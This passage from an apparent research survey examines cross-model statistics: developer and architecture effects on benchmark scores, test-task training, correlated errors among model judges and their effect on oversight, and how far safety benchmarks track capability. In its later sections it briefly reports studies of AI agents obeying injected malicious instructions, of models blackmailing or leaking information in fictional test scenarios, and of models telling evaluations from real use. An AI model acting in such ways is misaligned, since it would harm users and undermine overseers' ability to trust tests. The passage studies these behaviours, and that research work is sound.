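| RMSNorm | Keeps activations in a stable range with a simpler calculation | +0.023 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares stored values between parts of the attention layer to save memory | +0.034, less certain |

These effects are about 1.5, 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points, and the effects of the other features are near zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that architecture matters less than scale and data.

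That conclusion is plausible, but even these small effects may not be due to architecture. Grouped-query attention is meant to make models run more efficiently, and there is little reason to expect it to raise accuracy. It became common only in 2023, so models that use it also tend to have newer training data. The comparison doesn't adjust for that difference, only for parameters and tokens.

The correction is also weaker here than in medicine, where each estimate usually comes from a separate trial. Here, about six estimates come from different benchmarks but the same models. If developers released only the RoPE models that turned out well, all of these estimates would be too high, and the line would not show it.

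### How much depends on the developer?

A company's name can stand in for everything it does differently, including things it keeps secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this idea to compare 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The outcome was each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after a correction for guessing. They fitted

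ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, and C is training compute. "Period" adjusts for which of three release periods the model belongs to, "developer" adjusts for who made the model, and "remainder" is whatever is left over for each model.

Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% would therefore be expected to score about 69% with ten times the compute. The same number converts any other effect into compute. If a developer's effect is ν, its models score as if they had M times their actual compute, where

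0.789 × log₁₀ M = ν, so M = 10^(ν/0.789)

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Equivalent compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Google | 0.63 | about 6 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | about 10 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.41 | about 61 |

All these effects are relative to a group of small developers. Many models in that group are probably fine-tuned versions of other companies' models, because the ten major developers account for only 122 of the 809 models, and 770 leaderboard entries come from 211 base models. The comparison is therefore not only between companies that trained their models from scratch.

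The factors are also less certain than they look. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the regression to the major developers' models alone, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 for the smaller models and by only 0.47 for the larger ones. An effect of 1.41 would correspond to about 19 times as much compute at the first rate and about 1,000 times as much at the second.

The published standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia, both below 0.1, understate this uncertainty. The team clustered the standard errors by developer, but the regression sets each developer's effect so that the residuals of its models sum to zero. Clustering therefore leaves out the variation between that developer's models.

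DeepSeek's low factor may be partly due to how the team counted compute. The team lists 10²⁵·⁸ operations for DeepSeek V3, which matches a calculation with all 671 billion of the model's parameters. But V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those would divide its compute by about 18 and make it look much more efficient.

The same choice affects the paper's main finding about the most capable models. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two, which accounts for a rise of 2.9 in the log-odds, more than the observed rise of 2.5. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, so the team repeated the analysis without models whose compute was estimated by outsiders. DeepSeek V3 was the best remaining model, and compute contributed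 1.5, compared with 0.7 for progress shared by all developers. Counting only DeepSeek V3's active parameters, with the rest of the regression unchanged, reduces the contribution of compute to about 0.5.

### Skill, teachers or test preparation?

A high developer factor could mean that a company is good at training models, or that it used compute that the calculation doesn't count. For example, in distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Mertens and colleagues say that a developer effect can reflect teacher models, among other things.

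Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, by removing parts of a larger model and training what remained on the larger model's outputs. The paper lists about 10²¹·⁴ operations for Minitron 4B. For 4 billion parameters, that means only about 100 billion training tokens, so the figure can't include the larger model's training. If a teacher model used 100 times as much compute as its student, adding the teacher's compute would raise the student's expected log-odds by 2 × 0.789, or about 1.6, which is more than Nvidia's entire advantage.

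Whether to count the teacher depends on the question. A company that already has a large model can make a good small one cheaply, so the low figure is a fair guide to its costs, but it is a misleading guide to what a newcomer without a teacher could do. Microsoft's Phi models raise a similar problem, because Microsoft trained them partly on synthetic text, and producing such text with a language model also takes compute.

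Another possibility is that some developers train their models on material that resembles the benchmark. The differences between one company's models are consistent with this. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficient on hard mathematics problems. They suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. The regression can't distinguish such targeting from skill or distillation, because all three raise the score without raising the recorded compute.

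### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found a way to test for this kind of preparation. They define training on the test task as using knowledge of the test during training, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. They regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating.

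They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, using the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point at which models start to beat chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the difference between newer and older models at equal compute. The newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.

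Nobody outside the companies knows how much test preparation most of these models had, so the team gave all of them enough extra preparation that earlier differences should no longer matter. It fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap between them shrank to about half a point on both tests.

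The team then tried to recreate the original gap using only older models. It fine-tuned copies of them on the same kinds of material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead of newer models over older ones. The copies differed from the originals only in this training, so the training must have caused the gap. Fine-tuning both groups once more reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

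Another check changed the test instead of the models. On ARC and HellaSwag, which test science knowledge and common sense, a model's answer is usually the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models did about equally well when tested this way. When the team listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by the probability of each answer, without listing the options, reduced their lead on it to 0.8 points. The newer models were better at answering questions in the multiple-choice format, but these results gave no evidence that they knew more.

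The adjustment also changes comparisons between families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing on MMLU. Afterwards, all three families followed about the same trend with compute. Comparing the three architectures on the original scores would therefore have largely measured test preparation.

On newer benchmarks, the adjustment worked less well:

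| Benchmark | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH, level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

One reason may be that most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the team cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Mertens and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, so test preparation could explain some of their developer effects, but these results can't show how much.

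### What the adjusted scores measure

For the adjustment to work, additional training on the task must eventually stop helping. A model that has already seen a million multiple-choice questions and one that has seen none should be equally well prepared after both train on 100,000 more. The older models' success in catching up supports this assumption, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that fine-tuning a finished model has about the same effect as including similar material in pretraining.

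The adjusted scores still rose steadily with compute, so the fine-tuning didn't erase differences between models in general. On MMLU, the remaining effect of being newer was −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9. On GSM8K it was 0.0, but with a standard error of 3.2, so newer models could still have a real advantage of up to about 6 points.

A result near zero can also come from two effects that cancel out. Newer developers often train small models on far more data than would make the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. This should lower scores at equal compute, yet Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar training compute. Better data or architecture may have offset the loss.

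A more basic objection is that fine-tuning changes what the test measures. For someone who plans to use a model without further training, a newer model that already performs well really is better. In mathematics, test preparation is also hard to distinguish from teaching, because a model that has practised on 600,000 problems may simply be better at mathematics. The experiment shows that older models can gain most of the newer models' advantage with relatively little extra training, but it doesn't show that the advantage is illusory.

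Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept this distinction and call what they measure a model's "potential". They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. Without fine-tuning, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they ranked about 76% of model pairs the same way. With fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.76, which corresponds to about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

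The first principal component also explained more of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, 86% compared with 70% before. Observational scaling laws use several such components to describe what models can do, and some of the smaller ones may reflect uneven preparation more than separate abilities.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making every model's results depend on the same thing, such as how easily it learns from examples. To check, the team ranked the base models by how well they predicted recent text before any fine-tuning. This ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the agreement reflects differences between the models that already existed. Among instruction-tuned models, the average correlation was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

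The team left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than 20% of the models. Leaving these out may make the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. The method also requires suitable training data and permission to fine-tune, which some companies don't give for their closed models. Where fine-tuning is possible, adjusted scores would be a better outcome variable for regressions like those of Liu and colleagues, because differences in test preparation would no longer look like effects of architecture.

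### Comparing models with the same base

Researchers can also remove confounding by comparing only models that come from the same base model. These models share an architecture and pretraining data, so neither can explain why one model does better than another. This approach can't measure the effect of architecture, but it is useful for studying later training.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, applied this method to the scores of more than 1,500 leaderboard models on six benchmarks. They report a causal order in which general problem-solving improves instruction-following, which improves mathematical reasoning. If this is right, a developer could improve a model's mathematics by training it to follow instructions.

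The order comes from fine-tuned versions of four base models, two from the Llama 3 series and two from Qwen 2.5. Controlling for the base model matters because a stronger one can raise all three abilities, which would make them look causally connected even if they weren't.

Scores alone can't reveal which ability affects which, so Jin and colleagues rely on several assumptions:

- For each base, the abilities affect one another in a linear way and without loops. The strength of the effects can differ between bases.
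- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the abilities, with the same weights for every base.
- Apart from their effects on one another, the abilities vary independently among models with the same base.

The method first uses independent component analysis to split the scores into statistically independent influences. This works only if at most one of the influences follows a bell curve. The method then looks for the order of abilities that best fits all the base models. Even if every assumption holds, the data can't distinguish an ability from a mixture of that ability and those before it in the order, so the names of the abilities are partly interpretation.

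The independence assumption is the hardest to accept. A careful developer may fine-tune a model on good examples of both instruction following and mathematics, while a careless one uses poor examples of both. The two abilities would then be correlated across models even though neither affects the other. Controlling for the base model doesn't remove this correlation, because the difference arises during fine-tuning.

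The first link in the order is also fragile. When the team added two smaller base models, the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following, but the link from instruction-following to mathematics remained.

Jin and colleagues tested that second link directly by fine-tuning three base models on about 500 instruction-following examples. Scores on hard mathematics problems improved. This experiment is stronger evidence than the causal order, but it doesn't show that the models got better at mathematics. They suggest that some of the gain may come from the models following the test's instructions more closely.

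## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Two models can have the same benchmark score and still get different questions wrong. This matters for safety because developers often use one model to check another's work, or let several models vote. Suppose two models each get 10% of items wrong, and the second catches every mistake the first makes except on items it would also get wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, wrong answers go undetected on 1% of items, but if they fail on the same items, the check catches nothing and the figure is 10%. A majority vote of three such models on yes-or-no questions is wrong 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, and 10% of the time if they coincide.

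### Measuring shared mistakes

Models can share mistakes by being wrong on the same questions, and also by giving the same wrong answer. Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of either, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Here are two invented pairs of models answering four-option questions:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
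| Both right | 81% | 50% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 30% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.3% | 30% |
| Overall agreement | 81.3% | 80% |

Pair A's models make unrelated mistakes, spread evenly over the three wrong options, so they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions that both get wrong. Pair B's models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. The two pairs have nearly the same overall agreement.

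One remedy is to take only the questions both models get wrong and calculate the fraction on which they chose the same option. This fraction is 1/3 for pair A, the level expected by chance, and 1 for pair B. But it doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong, which matters most when one model checks another. To account for that, researchers can mark each answer as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and correlate the two models' lists. This error correlation is 0 for pair A and 0.58 for pair B, but it doesn't take into account which wrong answer each model gave.

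Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two in a measure called CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement for unrelated models, c_exp, is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer and k is the number of options. If every model is certain of its answers, p₁ and p₂ are simply the accuracies. Pair A then scores 0, and pair B scores (0.80 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or 0.66.

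### What the leaderboards show

In the largest survey, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers behind two leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 with four options | 60% | 33% |

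When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often than chance would predict for every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Some pairs agreed surprisingly often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

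The team then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by 5 points on Hugging Face and nearly 14 on HELM. The HELM regression doesn't adjust for architecture or size, which many developers on that leaderboard keep secret, so those factors may explain some of its larger accuracy effect.

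The Hugging Face models come from the 500 most accurate of 2,041, with at most five from any individual who fine-tunes other people's models. That limit keeps one uploader from dominating the sample, but many of the models still share a base model. The regression also counts each of the 60,726 pairs as a separate observation, though each model appears in 348 of them, so the published standard errors are probably much too small.

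Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Both studies used data from the same leaderboard, so they are not independent evidence for the trend.

### Grading and hiring

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a model's answers serve as the answer key for grading other models. The graded model then gets credit for every wrong answer it shares with the judge, and loses credit for every question that only it got right:

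judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the graded model got right

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the graded model on 60%. Both are wrong on 15%, and only the graded model is right on 5%. If they choose the same wrong option on a third of the questions they both get wrong, the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the model's answers and wrongly rejects another 5%, so the errors cancel and the grade is correct. If they do so on 60% of those questions, as on HELM, the judge wrongly accepts 9% and the grade is 4 points too high. In the real data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

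Goel and colleagues used a more realistic kind of judge, which marked written answers correct or incorrect without seeing the answer key. Nine judges graded 39 models on 8,707 questions, and the team measured how similar the models were using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

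The scores a judge gave to models correlated with their similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Much of that reflects accuracy, since better models are both more similar to a good judge and more often right. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The adjustment used multiple-choice accuracy, which may not fully measure the quality of the written answers, so some confounding could remain. The result could also arise even if judges have no preference for a familiar style, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer whichever model gives it, and similar models give that answer more often.

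The same team also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, a setup researchers use as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

Shared mistakes could also lead many models to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used various language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been a poor fit. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025), which tested 50 models on six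 prediction tasks, found that models are similar but rarely all reject the same person.

### Panels of models

The formula for effective sample size also applies to votes from several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average error correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

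On one data set, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two others, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison is demanding for the panel, because identifying the best judge requires some correct answers to test the judges on.

Stronger models don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs:

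| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, so choosing judges from several companies may add little. The mixed panel had the most effective votes, a measure of how much independent information a panel has, but it was less accurate than the three frontier models alone. A weak judge can add independent information and still make the vote less accurate.

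Two smaller results also show little or no gain from combining models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on four-option questions, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that the models collectively know the answers.

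### Hard questions and tempting answers

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, and their mistakes are unrelated within each half. Each model then has an overall accuracy of 60%. Both are wrong on 25% of questions, compared with the 16% expected if their mistakes were unrelated across the whole test. Their error correlation is 0.375, almost as high as that of Kohli's judges.

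Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If 75% of mistakes on a four-option question go to one wrong option and the rest are split evenly, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), which is almost exactly the average on HELM.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, a team that includes one of the survey's authors, reanalysed both leaderboards with this in mind. Their null model, the statement of how alike unrelated models would be, came from educational testing:

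chance that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The team treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula can also account for tempting wrong answers. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and correlated the differences between models.

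When easiness was fixed at the same value for all items, the models still looked highly correlated. When it could vary between items, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had argued that difficulty was not an important confounder, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But a mix of easy and hard questions can create a correlation even if there is none among questions of equal difficulty, as in the example above.

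The new null model has its own weakness, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. If every model makes the same mistake on a question, the null model treats the question as hard and attributes their agreement to that difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, those models looked almost unrelated. They looked more and more alike as the team added other companies' models, which got some of the same questions right. The same happened with 40 random forest classifiers that the team had trained to predict people's incomes.

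Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can attribute any pattern of shared mistakes to hidden properties of the questions, such as difficulty, leaving no excess agreement. Researchers therefore can't determine from the data alone how much flexibility is reasonable.

### Finding an outside measure of difficulty

Measuring difficulty without using the models under study can avoid the circularity. Kohli measured it by how much the 100 people who had labelled each item disagreed. Grouping items by that disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve, or 13.5% with finer groups. However, the items people disagree on may not be hard for models.

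Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the small open models performed. Adjusting for difficulty left the average correlation between frontier models unchanged at 0.47. But the frontier models' errors correlated only 0.07 with those of the small models, so this was a poor measure of difficulty for frontier models, and adjusting for it could hardly have made a difference.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of models from a set of 18, using the other 16 to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Some pairs shared significantly more mistakes than these estimates would predict, including pairs of recent models from different companies. Models acting as judges also tended to accept more wrong answers from models with which they shared these excess mistakes.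 The rank correlation was 0.51 on a measure that gives easy questions extra weight, and 0.29 without the weighting. Because the other models are used to estimate difficulty, mistakes that nearly all 18 share would be counted as question difficulty rather than as excess shared mistakes.

Errors in the answer key could also explain some of why more accurate models appear to share more mistakes. Suppose 4% of two-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models each make real mistakes on 4% of questions, independently of each other and of the faulty labels. Each model appears to be 92% accurate, and their error correlation is 0.46, because both lose marks on nearly all the mislabelled questions. If the models make real mistakes 30% of the time instead, the same answer key produces a correlation of only 0.03. Researchers could test this explanation by having experts recheck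 the questions that all the best models get wrong.

### A small sample with high correlations

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared only three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. The average was about the same (0.78) without the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster.

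These correlations are hard to compare with the others. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so each question's outcome is part of all three models' errors. Suppose 40% of questions resolve as yes and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.24 and each set of predictions has a variance of 0.04, so the error correlation is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or 0.86. A high correlation may only mean that the forecasters lack information. Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings have a similar problem, because the team subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating.

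The three correlations are precise for these models because the number of questions is large. The leaderboard survey could test whether developer, architecture or accuracy matters, but three models are too few for that.

### What to report

The right null model depends on the purpose. Someone running a panel of model judges needs to know how often the judges fail together for any reason, including hard questions, and can measure this directly on questions with known answers. To find out whether training methods make models too alike, a researcher has to separate the effects of shared training from those of hard questions and tempting wrong answers.

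Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers explain how they chose the models and questions, say which causes of agreement their null model allows for and why, and report results under several reasonable null models. It would also help to report separately how often both models are wrong and how often they agree when both are wrong, and to publish every model's answer to every question so that others can try a different null model.

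If the results disagree, Jo and colleagues advise looking for the reason. In their analysis, a null model with two kinds of ability split the Hugging Face models into two clusters. The clusters matched the models' developers and families better than they matched any subject, which the team takes as evidence of some real monoculture. On HELM, the models differed mainly in overall accuracy, and the team couldn't tell whether the models made unrelated mistakes or were too similar for the method to detect what they shared.

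## Safety scores compared across models

When models differ mainly in overall ability, a test meant to measure something else may measure ability instead. This is a particular problem for safety benchmarks, because a developer could train a larger model, get a higher safety score, and present a general gain in ability as progress on safety. Surveys are well suited to checking for this because they require only the scores of many models on safety and ability benchmarks.

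### How much of a safety score is capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models. The researchers rescaled the models' scores on each of 12 capability benchmarks to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each model's capability score was its value on the first principal component of these rescaled scores, which accounted for 71% of the variation. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

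The team then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, reversing the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The team treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
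|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Judges sentence pairs chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
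| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests disguised by a trick prompt | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Results can differ greatly even when benchmarks have similar aims. ANLI and the jailbreak test both measure how well a model withstands attempts to trick it, but only ANLI scores rose with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, which the text doesn't answer, and unambiguous ones, which it does. The correlation with capability was −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the unambiguous ones, which are close to an ordinary reading test. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting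 scores on the unambiguous questions as a safety result.

The clearest example is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. For answers given with confidence c, of which a share p are right, it equals

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 100% confident and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Lower scores are better, but the second model, which is perfectly calibrated, scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, while the overconfident model scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score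 is still useful for comparing two ways of adjusting one model's confidence, because the model's accuracy stays about the same.

### What the correlations leave open

A benchmark that correlates with capability can still measure something that matters for safety. If a stronger model repeats fewer dangerous misconceptions, its users are safer, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that if a problem shrinks as models grow, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that don't. Their argument assumes that the trend will continue in models stronger than those in the sample.

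A rank correlation of 0.82 means that capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the models' ranks on ETHICS. Training methods could affect the rest.

A strong negative correlation ties a benchmark to capability as closely as an equally strong positive one. WMDP's correlation with capability was −0.88, so in this sample it was largely a capability test with the scale reversed. Ren and colleagues consider it safe from misuse as a marketing tool, because a more capable model gets a worse score unless its developer does something about it.

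The team points out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The estimates are also rough. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7, and the actual interval is probably wider because several of these models are related.

### Do agent-safety benchmarks agree?

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether someone choosing a model to act as an agent could rely on a single safety benchmark. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison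 covers the 18 models that completed the other three.

Across 18 models, the team found a rank correlation of only +0.02 between two safety scores, one for correctly labelling harmless records as safe and the other for not doing the harmful tasks in AgentHarm. The first seven models alone had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. Models that labelled more of the harmless records correctly also did more of the harmful tasks, which one might have explained by supposing that less suspicious models are more obedient. When the team repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

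The 18 models come from eight developers. To check whether the result depended on any one developer, the team also recalculated the correlation eight times, each time leaving out one developer's models. With many independent models, the eight results would be similar, but they ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Recalculating from the published scores shows that the lowest value comes from leaving out OpenAI's six models and the highest from leaving out Meta's three. The near-zero correlation is therefore no more reliable as a general finding than the trade-off was.

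Meta's models matter so much because their scores are unusual. Llama 3.1 8B labelled only 4% of the harmless records as safe, the lowest share of any model, but had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well either by refusing harmful tasks or by failing at them.

The link with capability depended on how the team scored R-Judge:

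| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the benchmark's main score | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the shares of safe and unsafe records labelled correctly) | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity (share of safe records labelled correctly) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

R-Judge appears to mostly track capability on the first two measures but not on the third. Sample size also mattered. With the first nine models, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85.

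Another weakness of F1 is that a program can score 0.69 by labeling every record unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Such a program catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its labels are right, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored below 0.69, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

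Wang and colleagues then compared the benchmarks with other tests, adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores. AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled whole developers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that they measure the same thing, but not that either measures safety in general. Among the original models, those with higher MMLU and GPQA scores were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safety). This correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger set of 40 models, but it is unclear from the data whether the change is real.

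### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

Trends in evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from ordinary use, can depend strongly on the choice of models and measure. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported its power law for models from Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. Only Gemma 3 contributed more than two sizes, so the trend relies heavily on comparisons between families. The paper describes ten models from these families but gives a total of 15, which may include the Qwen 2.5 models that it left out of the main analysis.

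The paper excludes Qwen, citing unusual results and earlier reports of benchmark contamination, meaning training on test questions. An appendix shows that evaluation awareness didn't increase with model size in Qwen 2.5. Excluding a model family partly because of its odd results makes the trend look more regular than it is. The paper kept the largest Gemma 3 model even though it had an unusual pattern similar to the largest Qwen model's, with its strongest signal in the third layer.

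Manek included Qwen, tested more sizes per family, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from real use.

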